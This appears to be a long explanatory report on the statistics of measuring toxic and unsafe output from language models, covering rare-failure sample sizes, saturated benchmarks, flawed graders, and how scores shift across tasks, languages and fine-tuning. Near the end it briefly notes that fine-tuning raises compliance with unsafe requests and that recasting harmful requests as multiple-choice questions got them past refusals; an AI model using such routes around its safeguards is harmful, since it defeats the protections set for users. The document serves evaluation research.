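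The estimate of 7 per 100,000 for Claude 3 Haiku could be too low or too high, because it omits toxic replies to ordinary prompts and includes replies that aren't toxic. The calculation doesn't show which error is larger. The formula is better suited to showing that one kind of failure is likely to be ten or a hundred times as common as another.

### How many replies it takes to see a rare failure

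Testing the model on a random sample of real prompts instead would directly estimate the rate of toxic output in use, without weighting. But toxic replies are so rare that a sample the size of an ordinary benchmark may produce none.

Suppose that a model answers n randomly chosen prompts without a single toxic reply. If its true rate is R, and the replies are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − R)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

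(1 − R)ⁿ = 0.05, so R ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 prompts, the limit is 0.3%, or 300 per 100,000. That is nearly eight times the 39 hateful turns per 100,000 that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4. A model with GPT-5.4's rate would produce no hateful replies in about two out of three tests of 1,000 random prompts.

The same equation gives the number of replies needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure:

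n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − R)

Ruling out a rate of 39 per 100,000 takes about 7,700 replies with no failures. Ruling out GPT-5's measured rate of 11.4 per 100,000 takes about 26,000. Williams and colleagues wanted to detect new kinds of misbehaviour at about 3 per 100,000, and ruling out a rate that low takes about 100,000.

A test with zero failures should never be reported as showing a zero rate. When Williams and colleagues compare rates as ratios, they add half a failure to each count and one to each sample size. This avoids dividing by zero, and it gives a rate of about 50 per 100,000 when none of 1,000 replies fails.

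Measuring the rate also takes far more replies than seeing one failure. The standard error of a count of rare events is roughly the square root of the count, so a count of 100 has a standard error of about 10%. A tester would need about 256,000 replies to expect 100 hateful ones at GPT-5.4's rate.

Comparing models takes many replies for the same reason. In about half of all tests on 1,000 random prompts, models A and B would both get a perfect score, even though A's rate is more than three times B's. A tester would need around 40,000 replies from each model for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. On the benchmark of hateful requests, where they fail 1% and 5% of the time, about 280 replies from each would be enough.

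This explains much of the appeal of difficult prompts, which produce enough failures to tell models apart with a few hundred replies instead of tens of thousands. But they show only which model handles difficult prompts better. In the example, 280 replies would usually be enough to show convincingly that A is ahead, and more replies would only strengthen a conclusion that is wrong for everyday use.

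These sample sizes assume that each reply comes from a separate, randomly chosen prompt. Sampling many replies to each of a few prompts is less informative, because some prompts are far riskier than others. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) describes tests of several models on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, most of which never led to toxic output. In the sample, 0.6% of responses from one of the models, OLMo, were toxic.

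To take an extreme case, suppose one prompt in 1,000 always draws a toxic reply and the others never do. A tester who collected 25 replies to each of 40 prompts would have 1,000 replies but a 96% chance of seeing no toxic ones. With one reply to each of 1,000 prompts, that chance would be 37%.

### Scores at the ceiling

A model that already scores 100% on a benchmark can't score higher, even if it improves. Differences between models become hard to detect well before that point. Suppose a new model fails on 0.01% of prompts and its predecessor failed on 0.1%. On a benchmark of 1,000 prompts, both models would get a perfect score about a third of the time, despite the tenfold improvement. When their scores did differ, the gap would usually be one or two prompts, which could easily be chance.

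Scores on OpenAI's standard test of disallowed content were close to the maximum by August 2025, when the company published its GPT-5 system card, and so were scores on its jailbreak tests. On prompts about violence, the share of safe replies rose from 99.2% for the earlier o3 model to 99.9% for gpt-5-thinking, the slower of the two main GPT-5 models. The failure rate fell to an eighth of its previous level, and any later model could gain at most another 0.1 percentage points.

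A saturated benchmark no longer measures progress, but it can still reveal a large decline. If a model's score drops from 99.9% to 95%, something has gone wrong with how it handles those prompts. The benchmark remains useful for checking that old problems haven't returned.

The production rate can still change when the score is at its maximum. If model A refused every hateful request, its score would be 100% and its production rate about 50 per 100,000, all from ordinary prompts. An update that doubled its failure rate on ordinary prompts would raise the production rate to about 100, and one that halved it would lower the production rate to about 25, but neither would change the score.

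A harder test, such as OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, makes differences between models visible again, but its prompts are also less like the ones users ordinarily send. A model that scored 99% on the old test might score 80% on the new one, even though its users would see the same amount of toxic output as before.

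## How much of a toxicity score comes from the grader?

The calculations so far have assumed that every reply is graded correctly. But a grader can pass a toxic reply or flag a clean one, so a published score reflects the grader as well as the model. The grader's mistakes matter more as toxic replies become rarer.

### How Perspective turns text into a number

Much of the older work graded text with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) describes the usual way of building such a classifier. Crowdworkers read a comment and say whether it is toxic, and the share who say yes becomes its toxicity score. A neural network learns from many such examples to predict the score of new text. Researchers usually count a text as toxic if it scores above 0.5.

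The score measures how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) explain in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a text scoring 0.7 isn't necessarily worse than one scoring 0.5. The classifier is only more certain that it is toxic, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat.

Researchers disagree about whether to take the probability literally. Welbl and colleagues describe the scores as calibrated, which would mean that about 70% of texts scoring 0.7 are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues call them uncalibrated, because Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic. Both descriptions could be right, but for different collections of text. If 0.7 is accurate for an evenly split collection, toxic texts get that score 7/3 times as often as clean ones. In traffic where only 1% of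 texts are toxic, the chance that a text with that score is toxic would be

(0.01 × 7) / (0.01 × 7 + 0.99 × 3) ≈ 2.3%

Perspective can also misscore model output that is long or cut short. Hartmann and colleagues report that it scores only the first 501 characters of a text, so it would miss an insult later in a chatbot's reply. Welbl and colleagues point out that the 20-token limit in RealToxicityPrompts can cut a harmless word down to "ass", which may trigger the classifier.

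### Harmless text flagged, abuse missed

Some of Perspective's false flags come from words that often appear in insults. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective flagged tweets in African-American English more often than tweets in the English typical of white Americans. Piedras and colleagues wrote 18 harmless sentences containing swear words, and Perspective rated all 18 as toxic.

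Perspective also misses abuse in polite language. It gave "We don't admit people from your race in this forum" a score of 0.36, but gave 0.67 to the harmless sentence "It's so freaking crazy that he surfed a 40-foot wave". Both come from a set of 250 sentences by Piedras and colleagues. Perspective caught only 5% of the toxic sentences in the set, while GPT-3, with a few examples in its prompt, caught 52%.

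The 5% is not Perspective's normal detection rate, since the researchers wrote the sentences to fool it. They tried out more than half of the toxic ones on Perspective beforehand and kept those that scored below 0.5. They also rated the sentences themselves. On 1,000 tweets from an independent hate-speech benchmark, Perspective did almost as well as GPT-3, with an F1 score of 0.48 against 0.52. (F1 combines the share of toxic texts caught with the share of flags that are right, and 1 would be perfect.)

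A general toxicity score may also not rise when a model becomes more misogynistic. *Measuring Misogyny in Natural Language Generation* (2023) fine-tuned one copy of an open model on posts from r/Incels, a misogynistic forum that Reddit banned in 2017, and another on posts from r/ForeverAlone, a forum about loneliness where earlier studies had found much less misogyny. Both copies then continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The researchers scored the continuations with Detoxify, an open classifier trained on some of the same data as Perspective, because Perspective's free quota was too small.

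Detoxify's scores did not clearly separate the Incels model from the ForeverAlone model. On the worst-case measure, the Incels model looked less toxic than the original model, though it looked more toxic when the researchers counted how many continuations Detoxify flagged. As expected, the Incels model used more terms from a list of misogynistic language compiled by specialists than the ForeverAlone model did. The list had an advantage, because its compilers had studied misogyny in similar Reddit communities. The results are preliminary, and the researchers had not yet read and analysed the continuations. Still, a developer who relied on the worst-case score would have concluded that training on r/Incels made the model safer.

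### When developers train against the grader

A grader's errors can also affect the model if developers use the grader to reduce toxicity. In 2021, Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind tried this with a model of 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They removed documents that scored high on Perspective from its training data. They also filtered its output with a separate classifier and, in some tests, steered the model away from toxic text during generation.

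Combining the output filter with the strictest data filter, which kept only 22% of the documents, improved the automatic scores. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 87% to 8% on toxic prompts and from 44% to 1% on non-toxic prompts.

Welbl and colleagues then asked people to rate 300 continuations for each version of the model, with at least three raters per continuation. Because high scores had become rare, the researchers included extra high-scoring continuations and weighted the results to compensate. People's average toxicity ratings also fell, broadly in line with the automatic scores, so the reduction in toxicity was real.

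But after the strongest interventions, people judged most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. The interventions had removed truly toxic text, which left false flags as a larger share of the total. In the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A developer could lower the score further just by making the model avoid that word.

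The data filtering had already moved the model in that direction. The strictest filter made it worse at predicting text in general, about as bad as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The damage was greater for text about actresses than about actors, and greater for text about minority ethnic groups than about European Americans. It was also greater for tweets in African-American English. None of this worsens a toxicity score, and a model that never writes about gay people may even get a better one.

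The automatic scores also showed a difference between dialects that did not appear in people's ratings. After filtering, the chance of at least one flagged continuation was 22% for prompts in African-American English and 14% for the other tweets. People's average toxicity ratings were 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, with margins of error larger than the gap between them.

Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers in which researchers also used Perspective to filter training data. If researchers then grade the model with Perspective, the scores can't reveal Perspective's mistakes, because the model has learned to avoid whatever Perspective flags.

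### The same text with a different score

The same text can get different toxicity scores at different times. Jigsaw retrained Perspective over the years, often without announcing it. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 dataset. The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Of the 25,000 full sentences originally in the most toxic quarter of the scale, only about 5,200 remained there.

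HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford, mixed old and new scores on its leaderboard because it graded each model's output when the model joined and kept that result. When Pozzobon and colleagues regraded all the output in April 2023, the share of toxic continuations from OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. That moved it from 35th place to 23rd out of 37, where first is least toxic. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped from 31st to 34th although its share stayed at 10.1%. The least toxic models barely moved, so the old ranking was still a fair guide to the top places, but not to the lower half, where scores were close together.

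Comparisons between detoxification methods changed as well. One method, UDDIA, had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% when its developers published it in 2022. A few months later, the same text scored 23.6%. The developers had compared UDDIA with older methods whose scores they copied from an earlier paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything with one version of the grader, UDDIA did worse against the other methods than in the original comparison.

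Nobody will be able to repeat such a check once Perspective closes at the end of 2026. As of October, the service still runs for existing users, but Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can keep studying how Perspective behaved, but researchers can't use these scores to grade what a new model writes.

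Jigsaw offers no help moving to another service, and no single grader has taken Perspective's place. Many developers now use a general language model given written instructions, often called a judge. Others use guard models, language models trained to label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) compare their company's guard with more than a dozen open ones, including Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

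### Four graders on the same replies

With so many graders in use, it matters how far they agree. Gugg and colleagues, who mainly studied how scores change with the task and subject matter, also ran four graders on the same replies. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of replies on which two graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one flags a reply. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance. By a common convention, values up to 0.20 count as slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 as fair, 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

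Kappa is useful because graders that flag very few replies agree on most replies even when they flag different ones. Suppose two graders each flag 20 of 1,000 replies but have only 4 of those flags in common. They agree on 96.8% of replies, the 4 they both flag and the 964 they both pass. Chance alone would produce 96.1% agreement, so kappa is only 0.18.

Gugg and colleagues compared every pair of graders on each of four benchmarks, which gave 24 kappas. Of these, 22 were below 0.20, and the highest was 0.384.

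Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what the four graders were built to judge, rather than from error. The Longformer classifier detects refusals, Perspective detects rudeness, and ToxDectRoBERTa detects toxic language. The Llama 2 classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, checks whether the model carried out the request. A polite guide to shoplifting should fail the Longformer and Llama 2 checks but pass Perspective. On the Do-Not-Answer replies, the kappa between Longformer and Perspective was 0.002.

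The two highest kappas were between graders that perform similar tasks. Longformer and the Llama 2 classifier reached 0.384 on HarmBench, and Perspective and ToxDectRoBERTa reached 0.331 on RealToxicityPrompts. Gugg and colleagues suspect that shared training data or similar designs explain the higher agreement, but the similar tasks seem to explain it equally well.

Agreement was poor even between the two graders of toxic language. Outside RealToxicityPrompts, the kappa between Perspective and ToxDectRoBERTa ranged from 0.08 to 0.12. If a developer replaced one with the other, the toxicity rate might stay about the same, but the replies flagged as toxic would be largely different.

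### Language models as judges

Language-model judges agree with people much more closely than those four graders agree with one another. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.64 between GPT-4o and 18 human annotators on 3,000 replies covering several South Asian languages. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports 0.74 for final replies in a balanced sample of 80. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports the highest of these figures, 0.86, based on one person's labels for 185 replies.

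People don't agree perfectly with each other either, which limits how high agreement between a grader and people can meaningfully go. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the kappa between the judge and people was 0.71, within 0.05 of the kappa between two people. The raters in the 2021 DeepMind study agreed with each other only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a similar scale.

A newer and more capable judge still makes many mistakes relative to how often models produce toxic output. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 disagreed with manual safety judgments on 31 of 300 conversations, or about one in ten. The conversations involved images and everyday hazards, which may be harder to judge than an insult.

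Most of these studies tested judgments about unsafe content in general, so they are only indirect evidence about toxic language. Judges' accuracy depends on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance. Open abuse is probably among the easier cases. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* (2026) summarises a survey by Google researchers, which found that sarcasm and coded hate remain difficult. The survey also found that models tuned to follow instructions tend to miss abuse, while models trained on human preferences tend to flag too much.

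Guard models can also learn to classify the prompt instead of the reply. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of their guard on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. It classified only 13.9% of the pairs correctly because it was relying on the prompt. Almost 98% of the unsafe replies in its training data were harmful from the first word, so the prompt was usually enough to predict the label. Further training on replies designed to correct this flaw made the guard considerably more accurate. A grader with the same flaw would fail a model for politely declining a hateful request, and the model's score would mostly reflect which prompts the benchmark contained.

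### When toxic replies are rare

A grader that works well on a benchmark can give a badly wrong production rate, even if it is equally accurate on both. Suppose it catches 90% of toxic replies and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. The share of toxic replies a grader catches is its sensitivity, Se, and the share of clean replies it passes is its specificity, Sp, here 99.9%. If the true rate is R, the grader reports

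F = Se · R + (1 − Sp) · (1 − R)

For four true rates, the results per 100,000 replies are:

| Truly toxic | Toxic replies flagged | Clean replies flagged | Reported rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | 9,000 | 90 | 9,090 (9.1%) | 1% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 900 | 99 | 999 | 10% |
| 39 | 35 | 100 | 135 | 74% |
| 11.4 | 10 | 100 | 110 | 91% |

If 10% of outputs are toxic, a plausible rate on a hard benchmark, the grader's score is slightly too low. If 1% are toxic, its false positives and false negatives happen to cancel out. If 39 in 100,000 are toxic, the rate OpenAI reported for hateful turns from GPT-5.4, the score is more than three times the true rate, and about three in four of the grader's flags are false.

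False flags also make models look more alike than they are. A true rate of 39 is 3.4 times a true rate of 11.4, but the reported rates of 135 and 110 differ by less than a quarter. If a developer halved the true rate from 39 to 19.5, the reported rate would fall only from 135 to about 118.

A high kappa from a validation study doesn't rule this out. The grader in the example would have a kappa of 0.94 against the true labels if 10% of replies were unsafe, but only 0.40 if 39 per 100,000 were. Researchers usually validate graders on samples with many unsafe replies, so the kappa they report is higher than it would be where unsafe replies are rare.

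If one knows the sensitivity and specificity, one can solve the equation for the true rate:

R = (F + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Medical researchers use this standard correction for an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. A reported rate of 135 per 100,000 gives a corrected rate of (0.00135 − 0.001) / 0.899, or about 39 per 100,000.

When toxic replies are rare, a small error in the assumed false positive rate can greatly change the corrected figure. If the grader flagged 0.12% of clean replies and the developer assumed 0.1%, the grader would report about 155 toxic replies per 100,000, and the correction would give 61 instead of 39. An error in the assumed sensitivity changes the result less. If the grader caught 80% of toxic replies and the developer assumed 90%, the corrected figure would be about 35.

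Most validation samples are too small to establish the false-flag rate this precisely. Showing that it is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean replies with no false flags, and many of the studies above used a few hundred replies or fewer. The correction also assumes that the grader is equally accurate on every model. Welbl and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that, because so many of the false flags on their filtered model involved identity terms.

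A sample with equal numbers of replies labelled safe and unsafe can easily overstate a grader's sensitivity, the share of unsafe replies it flags. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a human check of 100 replies that GPT-4o-mini had labelled unsafe and 100 that it had labelled safe. The reviewers agreed with 99 of the unsafe labels but found that 13 of the replies labelled safe were unsafe. In this sample, GPT-4o-mini flagged 99 of 112 unsafe replies, or 88%. If it had labelled only one reply in ten unsafe across the whole experiment, with the same error rates, it would have correctly flagged 99 of every 1,000 replies and missed 117, for a sensitivity of 46%.

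A low reported rate does at least limit the number of false flags. OpenAI's grader flagged 11.4 GPT-5 turns per 100,000 as hateful. Even if every flag was false, the grader wrongly flagged at most about 0.011% of clean turns, apart from sampling error, which is roughly a ninth of the false-flag rate in the example. If its false-flag rate was no higher on GPT-5.4, at least 27 of the 39 turns it flagged per 100,000 were actually hateful. But GPT-5.4's style or its users' requests could have caused more false flags.

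Developers can also have people check the flagged replies. In the example, the checkers would read only about 135 of the 100,000 replies and identify the 35 that are truly toxic, as far as people can agree on what is toxic. The grader's 4 misses would remain among the nearly 100,000 unflagged replies, and a random check of 1,000 of those would have about a 4% chance of finding any.

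## Does a score earned on one task or benchmark hold on another?

Even without grading errors, a benchmark score measures a model only on the benchmark's own task, usually answering a request or continuing a text. People also use models to summarise complaints, translate letters and answer questions about finance or chemistry, and many companies fine-tune models for their own tasks. A score on direct requests is informative about these uses only if models would score about the same in them, or at least rank in the same order.

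### From answering to summarising

Gugg and colleagues tested whether scores carry over to summarising, using five chat models from 2023 and 2024. They first gave each model the inputs from four benchmarks in the usual way, then gave it the same inputs with an instruction to summarise them. The graders stayed the same. The table shows the percentage of replies that failed, first for direct replies and then for summaries:

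| Model | ToxiGen, hateful sentences: toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, toxic prompts: toxic | Do-Not-Answer: not refused | HarmBench: request carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0 → 2.4 | 5.9 → 3.6 | 3.4 → 22.6 | 3.5 → 2.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.0 → 19.8 | 0.5 → 17.6 | 2.4 → 44.7 | 17.5 → 11.5 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.8 → 28.5 | 3.2 → 21.3 | 3.0 → 34.5 | 31.5 → 29.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.5 → 29.0 | 3.2 → 18.1 | 8.0 → 62.5 | 39.0 → 25.0 |
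| Mistral 7B | 1.4 → 34.3 | 5.9 → 24.4 | 25.1 → 59.0 | 89.0 → 13.0 |

The level of the scores clearly did not carry over between tasks. Qwen2 scored 0.0% on hateful sentences, but a classifier flagged a fifth of its summaries of the same sentences. Gugg and colleagues call this a blind spot in standard tests and say that a well-aligned model should not reproduce harmful content when it summarises.

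It is less clear that the models behaved badly. The instruction was to write a summary that captured the "core intent" of the input without adding, omitting or rephrasing anything. Each ToxiGen input is a single sentence, so following the instruction on a hateful sentence produces something close to a copy. A toxicity classifier will flag that copy whether or not the output expresses agreement with it.

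The instruction also explains much of what happened on the other benchmarks. A summary such as "The user wants to know how to pick a lock" fails Do-Not-Answer because it isn't a refusal, even though it doesn't help anyone pick a lock. HarmBench counts a response as a failure if the model carries out the harmful request, and the instruction was not to "execute the input". A model that followed the instruction perfectly would therefore do worse on Do-Not-Answer and better on HarmBench, which is the pattern in the table. Mistral's fall from 89% to 13% on HarmBench probably reflects the instruction more than Mistral's safety.

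A summary that repeats a hateful sentence is still toxic output, though. If 1% of the messages a company summarises are hateful, GPT-3.5 would produce 15 toxic outputs per 100,000 summaries at its rate for direct replies, but 290 at its rate for summaries. A moderator who needs to know what a message contained may not mind the repetition, but the target of the abuse might. A summary that attributes the claim to its writer would suit both readers better. Someone would have to read a sample of the flagged summaries to find out how many do this.

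Non-toxic inputs rarely led to toxic summaries. The highest rate was 1.2%, for Mistral on ToxiGen's neutral sentences. How often a model writes toxic summaries therefore depends heavily on how much hateful text people give it.

On ToxiGen, the models' ranking held up better than their scores. Only GPT-3.5 and Mistral swapped places, and their scores had been almost equal. On the toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, however, Llama 2 went from joint last to first. It had refused 77% of the Do-Not-Answer requests even when told only to summarise them, so it may also have refused to summarise many of the toxic prompts. That would keep its toxicity rate low, but it would make Llama 2 a poor choice for summarising abusive complaints.

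### The same request in another field

Gugg and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the inputs to fit finance, sports, social media and chemical engineering while preserving any harmful intent. The models then responded directly, as in the original benchmarks.

Perspective flagged far fewer replies to the rewritten toxic prompts than to the originals. Gugg and colleagues' percentages imply that it flagged about 41 of roughly 1,100 replies from the five models on the original prompts, 9 on the finance versions and 5 on the engineering versions. The researchers conclude that technical vocabulary hides toxicity from the classifier. This is plausible because Perspective often misses politely worded abuse.

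But GPT-4o may also have made the prompts milder. Many toxic prompts contain insults or swear words, which are hard to keep in a sentence that sounds like finance, and a milder prompt gives the model less toxic text to build on. Claude 3 Haiku compared the rewritten toxic prompts with the originals and gave them average quality ratings between 4.0 and 4.3 out of 5, so some softening is possible. The models may also write more soberly about finance. Scoring the rewritten prompts with Perspective and having people read some of the replies would help separate these explanations.

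Refusal rates on Do-Not-Answer moved by less than six percentage points in every field. On HarmBench, the share of requests that the models carried out changed much more, and not always in the same direction:

| Model | Original | Finance | Chemical engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 3.5% | 0.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 17.5% | 19.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 31.5% | 29.5% | 40.5% |
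| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.0% | 7.5% | 46.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 89.0% | 15.2% | 81.9% |

GPT-3.5 failed more than twice as often as Qwen2 on the original requests, but less than half as often on the finance versions. With 200 requests per model, neither gap is likely to be due to chance. A bank that chose between the two models by the published benchmark could have picked the worse one for its purposes, if the finance versions resemble the harmful requests a bank would really get. Some of them may not, because a request for help with a violent crime has no natural equivalent in finance.

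### Other languages

*AIR-BENCH Live* includes Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese prompts, which can show whether a refusal score in English holds in other languages. The 12 models that answered the prompts scored about 0.03 lower on average across all four languages than in English. English makes up a quarter of the combined sample, so the drop for the other three languages alone is closer to 0.04.

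Individual models varied widely around the average. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 across the four languages, which implies an average of about 0.49 in the other three. It ranked fourth of the 12 models in English but joint eighth overall. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models scored slightly higher across the four languages than in English, though differences of 0.01 to 0.03 could easily be noise. The grader may also be less accurate outside English. All three added languages have plenty of text online, so the drop could be larger for languages with little.

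Jain and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest comparison of toxic text across languages, testing models in 17. On Perspective's scale from 0 to 1, GPT-3.5-Turbo's average toxicity was about 0.02 higher in the languages with the least available text than in those with the most, and Aya-101's was about 0.03 higher. Both models did badly in Hindi and Czech.

These gaps are small, and part of them may come from the test itself. The prompts were mostly different web texts in each language, and Perspective may not be equally strict in every language. For example, it used a separate classifier for German and Portuguese.

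Bloomz-560m, the smallest of the multilingual models that Jain and colleagues compared across languages, was also the least toxic. They suspect its toxicity scores were low because its continuations were short and of poor quality. Its continuations averaged 96 characters, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

### Do benchmarks rank models alike?

Weak writing can improve a model's score on refusal benchmarks too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) found this by testing 26 small open models, with between 124 million and 4 billion parameters, on five test suites. Four of the suites consist of harmful requests: AIR-BENCH 2024, HarmBench, SALAD-Bench (more than 21,000 prompts) and SimpleSafetyTests (100 short, blunt requests). The fifth, BBQ, measures social bias with multiple-choice questions.

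The suites often ranked the models differently. The average scores that Shaik and colleagues publish for three of them give these rank correlations, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation:

| Pair of suites | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| AIR-BENCH 2024 and HarmBench | 0.72 |
| SALAD-Bench and HarmBench | 0.57 |
| AIR-BENCH 2024 and SALAD-Bench | 0.32 |

A correlation of 0.72 is fairly high, but individual models can still rank very differently across benchmarks. StableLM 2 came first on AIR-BENCH but only around the middle on HarmBench, and OLMo 2 came fourth on AIR-BENCH but 24th on SALAD-Bench.

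Part of the disagreement with SALAD-Bench may come from how Shaik and colleagues converted its scores. SALAD-Bench's grader gives the probability that a reply is unsafe. To match the other suites, Shaik and colleagues turned these probabilities into grades of 0, 0.5 and 1, using different cut-offs for each model. Two models could therefore get different grades for replies with the same probability of being unsafe.

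A bigger problem is that AIR-BENCH gives 0.5 to replies that neither help nor refuse. GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, scored 0.59, ahead of the much newer and larger Llama 3.2 3B at 0.53, even though GPT-2 refused only 24% of the requests and Llama refused 50%. Most of GPT-2's score came from the 69% of its replies that the grader couldn't place in either category, often because a weak model's reply is incoherent or off topic. If such replies counted as failures, GPT-2 would score 0.24 and Llama 0.50.

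GPT-2 was safer than Llama in the sense that only 7% of its replies gave harmful help, compared with 43% of Llama's. This is probably because GPT-2 can't help with much of anything, so a more capable successor would lose that protection. The low rate is also no evidence that GPT-2 avoids toxic language.

Shaik and colleagues ranked 16 models using several ways of counting replies scored 0.5, such as treating them as failures or leaving them out. Rankings were more stable on SimpleSafetyTests, which has simpler prompts, than on HarmBench. The gap between a model's best and worst positions averaged 7.4 places on HarmBench but less than one on SimpleSafetyTests, where few replies scored 0.5.

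Answer format affected scores even on BBQ, which needs no judge. One small DeepSeek model scored close to zero because it often began its answer with a word like "Okay" instead of choosing A, B or C. Anyone who used BBQ accuracy to measure bias would have concluded that the model was extremely biased.

These results apply mainly to small models. On AIR-BENCH, models with at least 7 billion parameters received far fewer grades of 0.5, so incoherent replies should distort their rankings less. Larger models can still rank differently across suites, if only because the suites cover different harms.

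### Fine-tuning for a new job

A company that fine-tunes a model can't assume that the developer's published score still applies, even if the new training data are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two general-purpose datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They took 14,624 instruction-answer pairs from each, using versions without safety-related questions. After each of five passes through the data, the models responded to 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a classifier recorded whether they complied.

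Compliance rose substantially for both models on both collections, but the size of the rise depended partly on chance. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. After four passes through Dolly, one copy of Llama complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%. Someone comparing two training methods using one copy for each could mistake a gap of that size for a real difference between the methods.

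New training material seems to do more damage than the training procedure. When Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, its compliance was only slightly higher than the original model's.

Models that complied with more requests for hate speech after fine-tuning did not always write more toxic text. Fraser and colleagues used Perspective to score the toxicity of the replies that complied. Mistral's replies became more toxic after fine-tuning, both on average and at the extreme. Llama complied more often after fine-tuning, but the average toxicity of those replies changed much less.

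Individual replies show how this can happen. One prompt asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law. The fine-tuned Llama made a bland remark about the economy, which the classifier counted as compliance and Perspective scored at 0.04. Mistral's list of insults scored 0.90. Llama refused another prompt and scolded the user for being xenophobic. Perspective scored that refusal at 0.55, above the usual toxicity threshold.

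Three of the same researchers found a less uniform effect a year later. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should fine-tune a model until it does its new task well, as a company would, before measuring its safety. They trained four models on tasks with checkable answers and picked the most accurate version for each task. They then used Llama Guard to grade the replies to 1,840 unsafe prompts.

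After models were trained on school maths problems or on science questions with worked reasoning, the share of unsafe replies rose in four of the eight combinations of model and task and fell in the other four. Most of the changes were under two percentage points. The exception was Qwen 3 4B, which fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after the maths training and to 14.2% after the science training.

The same training could even make a model safer on one benchmark and less safe on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also analysed the 1,840 prompts separately by source. After the maths training, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original model on the SORRY-Bench prompts but less safe on a set of plainly harmful prompts from BeaverTails.

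After training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions that the model answers with a single letter, Qwen 3 4B's share of unsafe replies rose to 48.7%. But the models had learned the format so thoroughly that they also answered many of the unsafe prompts with a letter or a single word, and Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe. It also labelled the reply "FALSE" unsafe when a Llama model trained on true-or-false questions gave it to a user who had asked for help destroying the evidence of a murder.

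A model that loses capability can look safer or more dangerous, depending on the grader. GPT-2's incoherent replies earned half marks on AIR-BENCH. A grader that checks only for compliance would probably rate a one-letter reply as harmless, but Llama Guard often treated that kind of reply as a failure.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to another language model, and a high value is a rough sign of incoherence. They also suggest rewriting safety prompts in the format of the model's new task. A model that answers only in letters can still give harmful help by picking the wrong letter, and they cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2026) in which rewriting harmful requests as multiple-choice questions got them past models' refusals.

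## When scores were compared with production rates, did they agree?

Williams and colleagues compared benchmark scores for four of OpenAI's models with how often the models produced toxic output in deployment. With each new release, the benchmark failure rates for hate and harassment moved in the same direction as the production rates. But the failure rates gave little idea of how common toxic output was, and across nine categories of harmful content, the benchmark got the direction of change right in only 16 of 27 cases.

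### How the comparison worked

The benchmark was Challenging Prompts, which OpenAI describes in its GPT-5 system card as multilingual and "highly multiturn", meaning that conversations contain several rounds of messages. The failure rates come from the GPT-5.4 system card, except those for GPT-5, which OpenAI recalculated because its graders had changed since that model's release.

Challenging Prompts is closer to real chats than most benchmarks, and Williams and colleagues treat it as a strong example of a traditional test. If even this benchmark tracks production rates badly, there is little reason to expect invented requests to track them better, though the study did not test a benchmark of that kind.

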